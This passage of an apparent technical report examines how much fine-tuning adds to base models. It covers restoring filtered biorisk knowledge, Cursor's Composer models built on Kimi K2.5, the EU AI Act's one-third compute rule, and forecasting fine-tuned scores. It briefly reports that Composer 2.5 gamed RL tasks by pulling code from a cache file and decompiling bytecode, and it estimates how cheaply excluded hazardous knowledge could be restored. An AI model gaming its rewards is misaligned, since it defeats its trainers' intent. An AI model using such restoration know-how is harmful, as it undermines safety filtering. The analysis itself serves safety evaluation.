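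Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that some models of this kind quickly recovered excluded knowledge, and that they may have learned part of it from the remaining data anyway. One likely reason is that virus proteins follow much of the same chemistry as other proteins. A model that has learned the general patterns may need to learn only the details specific to viruses, whereas a language model trained without the hazardous papers may lack whole topics. The tests also differ, since the biological models are tested on predicting sequences and language models on answering an expert's questions.

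### A ceiling or a price

For someone who has the missing text, closing the gap depends on how much they can train on it. No experiment here found a point where more of the right text stopped helping, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped at a budget that many individuals could afford. Someone who has only the weights and a way to check answers faces something much closer to a hard limit, because RL can't reward a fact that the model never produces.

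Finding the removed text seems to be a bigger obstacle to restoring the knowledge than computing power. The 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, while pretraining one of the models took more than 15,000 chip-hours. If the removed material is in a public database, filtering delays a competent outsider by perhaps a few days. If experts would have to assemble it, or if few people have it, filtering could delay most outsiders for much longer.

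A developer can estimate how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning its own model on the best text it can get. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in a similar way before release for *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. For a filtered model, the test has to include the kind of material that the filter removed. A developer that fine-tunes only on general data would find that the knowledge gap remains, as O'Brien and colleagues did with encyclopedia articles, and could mistake a shortage of relevant text for a limit in the model.

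## The ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute: Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's Composer

When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, the ratio of fine-tuning compute to the compute that produced the base model was only about 0.0006. Both stages trained the same model, so the parameter count cancels and the ratio equals fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens.

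A small ratio suggests that most of the model's ability came from pretraining. A ratio near or above one means that fine-tuning used about as much compute as pretraining, or more, so it could have taught the model a great deal. The ratio is convenient for a regulator who knows the size of both runs, because it can be calculated without testing the model. But it is useful for judging a ceiling only if models with higher ratios have gained more from fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning described so far had a ratio far below one. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, provided two examples with ratios well above one.

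### How Cursor built Composer

In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a model for the programming agent in its editor, without naming the model it had started from. Outsiders soon found signs that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed this (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot also confirmed it, and said that Cursor had done continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

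Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Digital Applied (2026) quotes his post to the same effect. Cursor's training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of the pretraining, which would leave out RL, but Robinson was referring to all the compute.

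Composer 2.5 followed in May and starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The announcement came with a chart of the training compute. In *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, AI Insight Log read the chart as 85% from Cursor, 7.5% from Kimi K2.5 and 7.5% from Kimi K2, the earlier model from which Moonshot made K2.5. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) also gives 85%. On that reading, the ratio is 85/15, or about 5.7.

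According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, and finished this stage with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. It then ran RL on realistic programming jobs. The model attempted each job several times inside a copy of Cursor's software, with the tools a customer's agent would have, and received rewards for code that was correct, concise and well engineered. When an attempt grew too long to handle at once, the model wrote a summary and continued from there. The final reward also applied to the summaries, so training improved them too.

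For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild the feature so that the original tests pass. Cursor also added a kind of distillation that needs no stronger teacher. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the training software inserted a list of the available tools at that point in the text. It then trained the model without the list towards the probabilities the model had produced with it.

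### The compute in absolute terms

*Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters, out of a trillion in total, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. The usual rule then gives:

Kimi K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Kimi K2.5: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The two amounts are almost equal, which agrees with the equal 7.5% shares in the chart. Together they come to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Multiplying this total by 3 gives about 1.8 × 10²⁵ for Cursor's own training of Composer 2, and multiplying it by 5.7 gives about 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5.

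These estimates leave out Moonshot's post-training, any failed runs and the extra compute needed to process very long texts. They also assume that Cursor measured its shares in operations, which is doubtful. In RL, generating a token takes about 2 × N operations and training on it takes another 6 × N. At that rate, 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations would cover about 70 trillion tokens of RL, more than twice the number used in all of Kimi K2.5's pretraining. Cursor may have done that much RL, or it may have counted GPU time instead.

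The ratio depends on whether compute is measured in GPU time or operations, because chips perform far fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training on it. In Olmo 3's RL runs, generating text took five times as much GPU time as updating the model. Generating a token takes 2 × N operations and updating on it takes 6 × N, for a total of 8 × N. In the same GPU time, pretraining would have performed 36 × N. If all of Cursor's training were RL like this, a ratio of 3 in GPU time would be about 0.7 in operations. Part of it was continued pretraining, to which this reduction wouldn't apply, so the true ratio in operations would be between 0.7 and 3.

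The ratio also depends on which model is treated as the base. Kimi K2.5 is itself a modified Kimi K2, with a ratio of about 0.97. If Kimi K2 is the base, Composer 2.5 has a ratio of about 12, since K2 accounts for 7.5% of the total compute and everything after it for 92.5%.

### Scores against Kimi K2.5

The table gives percentage scores on three tests. CursorBench consists of tasks from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual uses real problems from software projects in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands. Kimi K2.6 is Moonshot's successor to K2.5, and its scores come from Moonshot's own site, Kimi.

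| Model and tester | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Moonshot | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2, tested by Cursor | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5, tested by Cursor | 63.2 (newer version) | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| Kimi K2.6, tested by Moonshot | – | 76.7 | 66.7 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual is 8.6 points using Cursor's score for Kimi K2.5, but 0.7 using Moonshot's. Both companies tested the same weights, with different surrounding software and instructions. Those differences changed the score by 7.9 points, nearly as much as the larger estimate of the gain from Cursor's training. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more certain, at 14.4 or 10.9 points depending on the starting score.

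Composer's largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, but Cursor wrote this test and trained Composer in the software that runs it. Kimi K2.5 wasn't trained in that software. This difference can't explain the whole gain, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Cursor hadn't trained either, scored 58.2% and 63.9% in the same software. The tasks are also closer to ordinary programming than those in most public tests. A typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and has a much shorter description.

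Independent testing provides some evidence that the finished model is good. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scored Composer 2.5 at 63 on its index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. These scores make it unlikely that Composer merely learned to do well on Cursor's own tests, but they don't measure how much it changed from Kimi K2.5.

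Moonshot had also already post-trained the Kimi K2.5 weights it published, so the comparisons measure what Cursor added to a finished assistant, not to a raw base model. A score from before Moonshot's post-training would probably have been lower, and the gain larger.

By the estimate above, Cursor's own compute almost doubled from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, and Composer's scores rose by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.6 on Terminal-Bench. If Kimi K2.5's pretraining sets a ceiling on these tests, Cursor had not reached it after spending three times the pretraining compute. Cursor will train its next, larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. It may expect diminishing returns from Kimi K2.5, but it may just as well want a bigger network or independence from Moonshot.

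Kimi K2.6 comes within about 3 points of Composer 2.5 on both public tests, though with different software around it. It also improved on K2.5 well outside programming, scoring 50.0% against K2.5's 27.8% on Toolathlon, which tests the use of many software tools. Composer is narrower, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that it couldn't write poems or help with taxes. Moonshot gives no training compute for K2.6 and doesn't state that it began from K2.5's weights, so its ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute is unknown. Moonshot's later coding model, K2.7-Code, adds little evidence because, according to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot did not rerun the broader public tests for it.

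### Average and best-of-K scores

Yue and colleagues found that RL made models more reliable but did not widen the range of problems they could solve given many attempts. Cursor, however, reports that both the average score and the best-of-K score rose during Composer 2's RL run, on tasks held back from training and on CursorBench. The best-of-K score takes the best of K attempts at each task, so it resembles pass@k. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* concludes that RL improved the model's "effective coverage of correct solutions" and did more than reweight a fixed set of them.

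Several features of the training make this plausible. Cursor used each of its problems only once, whereas the model in Yue and colleagues' own run trained on each problem about 29 times. Cursor also moved to harder tasks as the model improved, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for extending what a model can do. And programming jobs involve many dependent steps, so greater reliability on each step can let a model complete whole jobs that it couldn't before.

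The value of K matters, however, because Yue and colleagues' RL models fell behind only at large k. A rise in best-of-K at a small K would therefore fit their account as well as Cursor's. The comparison also begins after continued pretraining, so it measures only what RL added to Cursor's intermediate model. Testing whether Composer can solve jobs that Kimi K2.5 couldn't would require giving Kimi K2.5 the same tools and several hundred attempts at each. Cursor ran the existing tests itself, on a product it sells, and outsiders can't repeat them without its intermediate checkpoints.

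### The European Commission's one-third rule

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act use the compute ratio to indicate when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Act requires providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model, the documentation duties generally cover only the modification.

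If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the cut-off at a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and 10²³ otherwise, so the cut-offs are about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²² operations.

The Commission's reason is that most fine-tuning shouldn't create a new provider. It wants the duties to fall on those who significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses compute as a stand-in for such a change. It recognised that few modifications at the time might reach the one-third threshold, but expected the number to grow. The duties on providers began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to fine them from August 2026.

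Composer 2 would pass the threshold easily. A third of Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and Cursor used roughly nine times that. Even a ratio of 0.7 would be double the limit. The total for Composer 2, about 2.3 × 10²⁵, would also exceed the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk, although Kimi K2.5's pretraining alone would not. (Whether a model trained so heavily for one purpose still counts as general-purpose is a separate legal question.)

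The rule exists to assign duties, and regulators need a threshold that companies can check. Setting it at one third does not imply that models change little below it, and the earlier cases show that they can change a lot.

### Ratios and gains side by side

The next table uses the token counts that developers published for their starting models, except that Codex's starting model is assumed to have seen 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3. The estimate for DeepSeek's distilled model assumes that the 800,000 samples average 5,000 tokens each and that training made three passes through them.

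| Model | Tokens behind the starting model | Tokens of later training | Compute ratio | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 18 trillion | about 12 billion | 0.0007 | AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 72.6 |
| Llemma 34B | 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 0.02 | MATH | 12.2 | 25.0 |
| Minerva 540B | 780 billion | 26 billion | 0.03 | MATH | 8.8 | 33.6 |
| Llemma 7B | 2.5 trillion | 200 billion | 0.08 | MATH | 4.5 | 18.0 |
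| Minerva 62B | 780 billion | 109 billion | 0.14 | MATH | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Minerva 8B | 780 billion | 164 billion | 0.21 | MATH | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| Codex 12B | 300 billion | 100 billion | 0.33 | HumanEval | 0 | 28.8 |
| Composer 2 | 30.5 trillion | not published | 3 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 30.5 trillion | not published | 5.7 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 69.3 |

(The first score for Qwen2.5-32B is that of its official fine-tuned version, and Composer's are Cursor's own scores for Kimi K2.5.)

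The model with by far the smallest ratio gained the most, 56 points. Composer 2.5 gained 22 points at a ratio about 8,000 times higher. Points on different tests can't be compared directly, and a model that starts at 47% has less room to improve than one that starts at 16%. But the three Minerva models were trained on the same kind of text and scored on the same test. The smallest model had a ratio of 0.21 and gained 12.6 points, while the largest had a ratio of 0.03 and gained 24.8.

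Absolute compute fits the Minerva results better than the ratio does. Lewkowycz and colleagues used about 8 × 10²¹ operations to fine-tune the smallest model and 8 × 10²² for the largest. The largest model's ratio is low because its pretraining used so much compute, but that pretraining probably also helped it learn more from each new token. The ratio can therefore understate how much fine-tuning changes a strong base model.

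The subject of the training matters too. Meta's code training had a ratio of 0.25 relative to Llama 2, but it barely changed Code Llama 7B's MATH score. The Llemma team's training on mathematics was far more effective, with a ratio about a third as large.

A developer that spends only a few per cent of pretraining compute on fine-tuning therefore can't infer that fine-tuning added little or that its ceiling is low. None of the rows up to Minerva 8B reaches the Commission's threshold, and Codex is almost exactly at it. The fallback can also give a different answer from the main rule. If an outside company had trained Minerva 540B without knowing PaLM's compute, its 8 × 10²² operations would have exceeded the fallback limit for an ordinary model. If the company had known PaLM's compute, the same training would have used a tenth of the main rule's limit.

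The ratio doesn't always show where an ability came from. It seems to for the distilled Qwen model, since the ratio is tiny and the *LIMO* results suggest that the base supplied much of the mathematics. But GPT's pretraining accounts for three quarters of Codex's total compute, and most of what GPT had learned wasn't about code. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on the same code from random weights did just as well in the end.

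A high ratio also doesn't prove that the base hardly mattered. Before choosing Kimi K2.5, Cursor compared it with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on knowledge of programming libraries, keeping track of many successive edits, and predicting Cursor's own code. It would have had little reason to do this if enough fine-tuning could make up for any base at no extra cost. To measure the base's contribution, Cursor would have to run the same training on a weaker model and compare the results.

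### What the ratio leaves out

Distillation has a very low ratio partly because the ratio leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as the 3.5 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2.5-32B. Adding the teacher's pretraining to the fine-tuning compute would raise the distilled model's ratio from 0.0007 to about 0.95. The AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data as part of training, but generating the samples with R1 took only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, not counting any samples that DeepSeek discarded. A developer who didn't train the teacher can leave its pretraining out of the calculation, but the resulting low ratio doesn't show that little new ability could have entered the model.

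The ratio also counts good and bad training equally. The 100,000 NuminaMath solutions that made a Qwen model worse add far more to it than the 800 *LIMO* solutions that made the same model much better. In RL, part of the compute may go toward teaching the model to earn rewards in ways that nobody wanted. When Composer 2.5 had to rebuild deleted features, it once recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode. Cursor used monitoring tools to find such cases. Finding and decoding these files takes skill, but the tasks were meant to teach a different skill.

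When applied to RL, the usual rule for counting compute leaves out generating answers, which takes a quarter of the operations and five sixths of the GPU time under the assumptions above. Two companies could report very different ratios for identical RL runs by counting differently, and a company close to a legal threshold would have a reason to choose the lower figure.

Dollar costs give a better idea of who could do the fine-tuning. Suppose a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's samples would then cost about $3,000, and Cursor's training for Composer 2 about $25 million, or more if much of it was inefficient RL. At the same rates, using a third of a model's pretraining compute to fine-tune it would cost an outsider about $115,000 for Olmo 3 7B and about $2.8 million for Kimi K2.5. A fixed ratio therefore allows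 the largest modifications, in absolute terms, to the models that took the most compute to pretrain.

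## Predicting a base model's fine-tuned performance: the 801-30B checkpoints

The compute ratio is a poor guide to how much a model gains from fine-tuning, and nobody knows the ratio until the fine-tuning is over. A developer deciding whether to publish a base model needs to forecast the gain before then. The simplest way would be to use tests of the base model alone, which every developer runs anyway. In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) give evidence on how well this works from their training of 801-30B-A3B, a model from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI. It has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 11.8 trillion tokens.

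The team could afford only one full pretraining run and had to judge during it whether the model was still improving. They distrusted the base model's scores because a team can raise them in ways that reduce what later training adds. For example, mixing in fine-tuning examples too early may only give the base model gains that fine-tuning would have produced anyway. A base model can also score well while its answers lose the variety that RL relies on.

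### The same small fine-tuning run on every checkpoint

Cai and colleagues saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) throughout pretraining and ran SFT on 23 of them. The SFT dataset has 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the number used in pretraining. Mathematics, science and code each make up almost a third of it, and the rest is instruction-following data. The team trained earlier checkpoints for two passes through the dataset and later ones for one. They averaged the base scores over 22 benchmarks and the fine-tuned scores over 13.

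| Pretraining tokens so far | Passes through the SFT data | Base score | Fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | 2 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 7 trillion | 2 | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 trillion | 1 | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 11.5 trillion | 1 | 65.21 | 72.93 |

Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base score fell slightly while the fine-tuned score rose by 1.5 points. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion, the base score rose by 0.6 points and the fine-tuned score by 2.4. A team looking only at base scores might have decided that the run had stalled and stopped it early.

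The base and fine-tuned scores come from different benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much fine-tuning can add. The difference in trend may also come partly from the choice of tests. Seven of the 22 base benchmarks cover commonsense and trivia, and only five cover mathematics or code. The fine-tuned set leans towards competition mathematics and programming, which the SFT data also emphasised. If pretraining was still improving those skills and little else, the fine-tuned average would rise faster even if fine-tuning revealed nothing new. Running the same tests before and after fine-tuning would distinguish between these explanations.

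Cai and colleagues also used a rank correlation to compare the order of the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.796 for 13 checkpoints from the first 7 trillion tokens and 0.438 for ten later ones. The first figure is high mainly because the earliest checkpoints did worse on both measures. Among the six of those 13 with the best base scores, which are within 0.65 points of each other, the correlation works out at about −0.55.

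The team fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. In both groups, the order of the checkpoints by length of pretraining has a correlation of about 0.96 with their order after fine-tuning. Large random errors would have weakened that correlation, so chance can't explain the overall pattern. Within this run, the amount of pretraining predicted the fine-tuned order better than 22 benchmarks did, but it can't predict how high the scores will go or how the model compares with someone else's.

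### Comparing different models

Base scores did better at ranking models from different developers. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on the same SFT data and tested them on the 13 benchmarks and on five others that cover reasoning over long documents, obscure facts, and learning from material in the prompt. The base scores below come from a separate set of 13 tests.

| Model | Base, 13 tests | Fine-tuned, 13 tests | Fine-tuned, 5 other tests |
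|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.67 | 83.76 | 20.54 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.13 | 81.34 | 28.70 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 73.07 | 79.88 | 10.54 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 68.49 | 78.82 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.16 | 78.27 | 11.36 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.73 | 63.48 | 10.72 |

The first two columns of scores rank the models in the same order. When base models differ by several points, their averages are a reasonable guide to how they will rank after identical fine-tuning on similar subjects. The pattern doesn't hold on the five other tests, where 801 scored nearly three times as high as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning despite having almost the same base average. A developer worried about one ability therefore needs a test of that ability, because a general average can hide a strength or weakness in it.

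### A learning curve for fine-tuning

A single fine-tuned score also leaves open what a longer run would achieve. Cai and colleagues measured models repeatedly during fine-tuning and found that most scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of training:

s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

N is the number of training steps so far, and N₀ is the number at the first measurement. The constant b is the score at the first measurement, and k is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in N.

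On SWE-bench Pro, a test of long programming jobs, 801 scored 26.95 after 30 steps, and its fitted k was 9.15. Taking the first score as b, the formula gives a score after 1,922 steps of

26.95 + 9.15 × log₁₀(1,922 / 30) ≈ 26.95 + 9.15 × 1.81 ≈ 43.5

The measured score was 43.37. The formula predicts that a score of 50 would take 30 × 10^((50 − 26.95) / 9.15), or about 9,900 steps, roughly five times as many as the model had.

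The team fitted k to the whole run, including its end, so that close match isn't a successful forecast. Qwen3-30B-A3B shows how an early forecast could fail. It scored zero at its first three measurements, up to step 120, so a line through those points would have predicted zero forever, but it had reached 8.76 by step 1,922. Early scores were also a poor guide to the final ranking on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. Qwen3-30B-A3B led 801 by 40.04 to 31.32 after 55 steps, but 801 gained 8.62 points per tenfold increase in steps, while Qwen3 gained only 3.33. By step 697, 801 was ahead, and it finished at 48.65 to Qwen3's 46.26.

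The two models share an architecture and were fine-tuned on the same data, so the difference in how quickly they improved comes from their earlier training. The last stage of 801's pretraining included records of AI agents completing real software tasks. Some of its quick progress on SWE-bench Pro may therefore come from skills it learned in pretraining, which fine-tuning then elicited.

The curve has no ceiling, so it keeps rising as N grows and would eventually pass 100%. A developer can use it to estimate the N needed for a somewhat higher score, but not to find where improvement ends. Cai and colleagues have used it only to compare different models, and leave using it to choose between checkpoints of one run to future work.

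### The best score over several test formats

Scores also depend on the format of a test, as Jeong and colleagues found with medical models. Cai and colleagues therefore tested each checkpoint in several formats and kept its best score on each benchmark. For a multiple-choice question, one format shows the model five solved examples, another only tells it how to state the answer, and a third checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write anything. On HumanEval, the format that gave the highest score changed during pretraining. With a single format, a change in how well the model performs in that format could look like a change in its programming ability.

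Taking the best score also favors lucky results. If three formats are equally suitable and each score has an independent random error of about one point, the highest will be about 0.85 points too high on average. This error is larger than the whole spread among the six early checkpoints with the best base scores.

Cai and colleagues describe the result as a more complete estimate of the model's "capability ceiling". It is closer to a lower bound on fine-tuned performance, since anyone with the weights can use the best format and then train the model further. The large gains that Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from very short prompts suggest that it is still a better starting point for a forecast than a score from one arbitrary format.

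### Perplexity and its alternatives

Developers often track pretraining by loss or perplexity, both of which measure how badly a model predicts text. Larger models trained on more data usually have lower perplexity and do better after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity still predicts performance after fine-tuning when all the models are the same size.

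They made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters by pretraining it on another 100 billion tokens, varying the mixture of text, how they filtered it, and the training task. Some variants predicted the next token, some filled in missing passages, and some did both. They then fine-tuned every variant on commonsense questions, on questions with supporting documents, and on factual questions without documents. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked whether the one with lower perplexity also did better after fine-tuning.

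The model with lower perplexity did worse after fine-tuning in more than 60% of pairs on all three kinds of task. Choosing at random would have been more accurate, and choosing the model with higher perplexity would have been right most of the time. The mix of training tasks probably explains much of this. A model trained to fill in gaps gets less practice at predicting the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, but earlier research had found that filling in gaps helps with fine-tuning. The result may therefore not apply when all the candidate models were trained only to predict the next token.

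Other measurements did better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each one ordered correctly.

| Measurement on the base model | Commonsense | With documents | Facts without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Score on document questions, with five examples in the prompt | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| All measurements, combined by a trained classifier | 75 | 73 | 75 |

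(The classifier's figures come from variants that it had not trained on.)

Even the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time. It was right for about 90% of the pairs that differed most after fine-tuning, but close to chance for the pairs that differed least. Zeng and colleagues still found that a shortlist of its top seven or eight models always included the best one, which could save a company a lot of trial fine-tuning. But a developer assessing the risk of one model needs to know what score it will reach, not just that it will probably beat another model.

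Cursor reports a case in which a measure closely related to perplexity predicted performance after RL. Before training Composer 2, its researchers continued pretraining a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, on code with three different amounts of compute. They then gave each version the same short SFT and an identical RL run. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the loss after SFT predicted the reward each version earned after a fixed number of RL steps.

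The two results are compatible. Cursor's three versions differed only in how long they had trained on one kind of text, which closely resembled the later tasks, while Zeng and colleagues' variants had learned different things in different ways. But Cursor's evidence is weak, since three versions would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The developer also knew which version had trained longest, and that alone would have suggested the same order. The experiment supports continued pretraining as preparation for RL, but doesn't show how far RL could go beyond that number of steps.

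### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasting is hardest when every model a developer has scores at the level of guessing. On some tasks, models stay at that level until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and only then start to improve. Researchers call this emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate the threshold from models that haven't reached it. Fine-tuning a model on the task lets weaker models get off the ground, and more examples move the threshold further. They describe the score of a model with pretraining loss L as

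score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, A is how quickly scores improve once the loss is below the threshold, and E is the threshold itself. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The team fine-tuned many checkpoints on different numbers of examples and fitted the constants. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

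They fitted the formulas to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. A drop in loss of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. To test how early the forecast works, they removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit. On GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the method still worked with models that had used about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. On the other two tasks, which test commonsense and grammar, it needed models that had used about half the compute.

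This forecast uses weak fine-tuned models to predict how stronger models will perform without fine-tuning, the reverse of what a developer about to release a base model wants. But two observations behind it are useful here. First, models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss scored about the same after the same fine-tuning. Loss can therefore be a good predictor within a family of models trained on the same text in the same way, even though it failed in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Second, some checkpoints that scored at chance when prompted did clearly better after fine-tuning, so a chance-level base score is not evidence of a low ceiling.

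Snell and colleagues also tried their method on a harder case, the programming test APPS. The LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of its problems. The method predicted that models trained on the same data would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The team had no model of that size to check the prediction against. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out a latent ability, or it may hasten a change that further pretraining would have caused.

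### Which problems will fine-tuning fix?

Average scores don't show which problems a model learns to solve. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 fine-tuned versions of two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Different groups made most of these versions, nearly always with RL. Duan tested them on competition mathematics problems that the starting model solved in some, but fewer than a tenth, of its attempts.

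A prediction could fail because the method is bad or because the outcome is random. To tell these apart, Duan split the runs into two halves and checked whether they agreed on which problems had improved most. The halves agreed well enough that a perfect predictor should reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gains. Much of what RL fixes is therefore a stable property of the starting model. The problems themselves don't determine this, since the two starting models' gains had a correlation of only 0.25.

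Measurements taken before training captured little of this pattern. The starting model's own success rate on a problem had a correlation of 0.19 with the gain for the first model and 0.29 for the second. The best predictor was how often a larger model from the same family solved the problem, at 0.52 and 0.45. To find the share of the predictable variation that this explains, one divides by the highest attainable correlation for the same problems and squares the result:

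(0.52 / 0.95)² ≈ 30% and (0.45 / 0.91)² ≈ 24%

Duan then tried to predict the gains of one new run. The gains of a single existing checkpoint from a separate project had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 with the new run's gains, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best measurement on the starting model. Part of this difference arose because both sets of gains used the same estimate of the starting model's success rate and so shared its errors. When Duan used separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the 0.28 and 0.16 for the best measurement on the starting model.

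This is a problem for a forecast made before a first release, because outsiders haven't yet made any checkpoints from the model. Checkpoints from another model are a poor substitute, given how little the two starting models had in common. Duan's results are a good reason for the developer to do some fine-tuning of its own, but its trial runs will reflect the methods and data it has at the time. The study also left out problems that the starting model never solved in its samples. Those problems matter most for judging whether fine-tuning can add an ability that seemed absent.

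Final accuracy was easier to predict than gain, because problems that a model solves more often before training tend to stay easier for it afterwards. The measurements explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy. A developer that has set a limit on the final score can therefore predict whether a model will exceed it somewhat better than these weak results for gains suggest.

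### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

801's base score stayed flat while the model continued to improve. A base model can also improve while its fine-tuned performance gets worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving until its pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the final checkpoint did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than one from 2.3 trillion tokens. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

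The proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) had a similar effect. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining still helps. Eventually the damage outweighs the improvement. Smaller updates reduce the damage, but the model learns less of the new task.

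The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in more than the amount of data. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and the effect remained. It did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. There is no sign of it in 801 either, whose fine-tuned scores were still rising at 11.5 trillion tokens, or about 380 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

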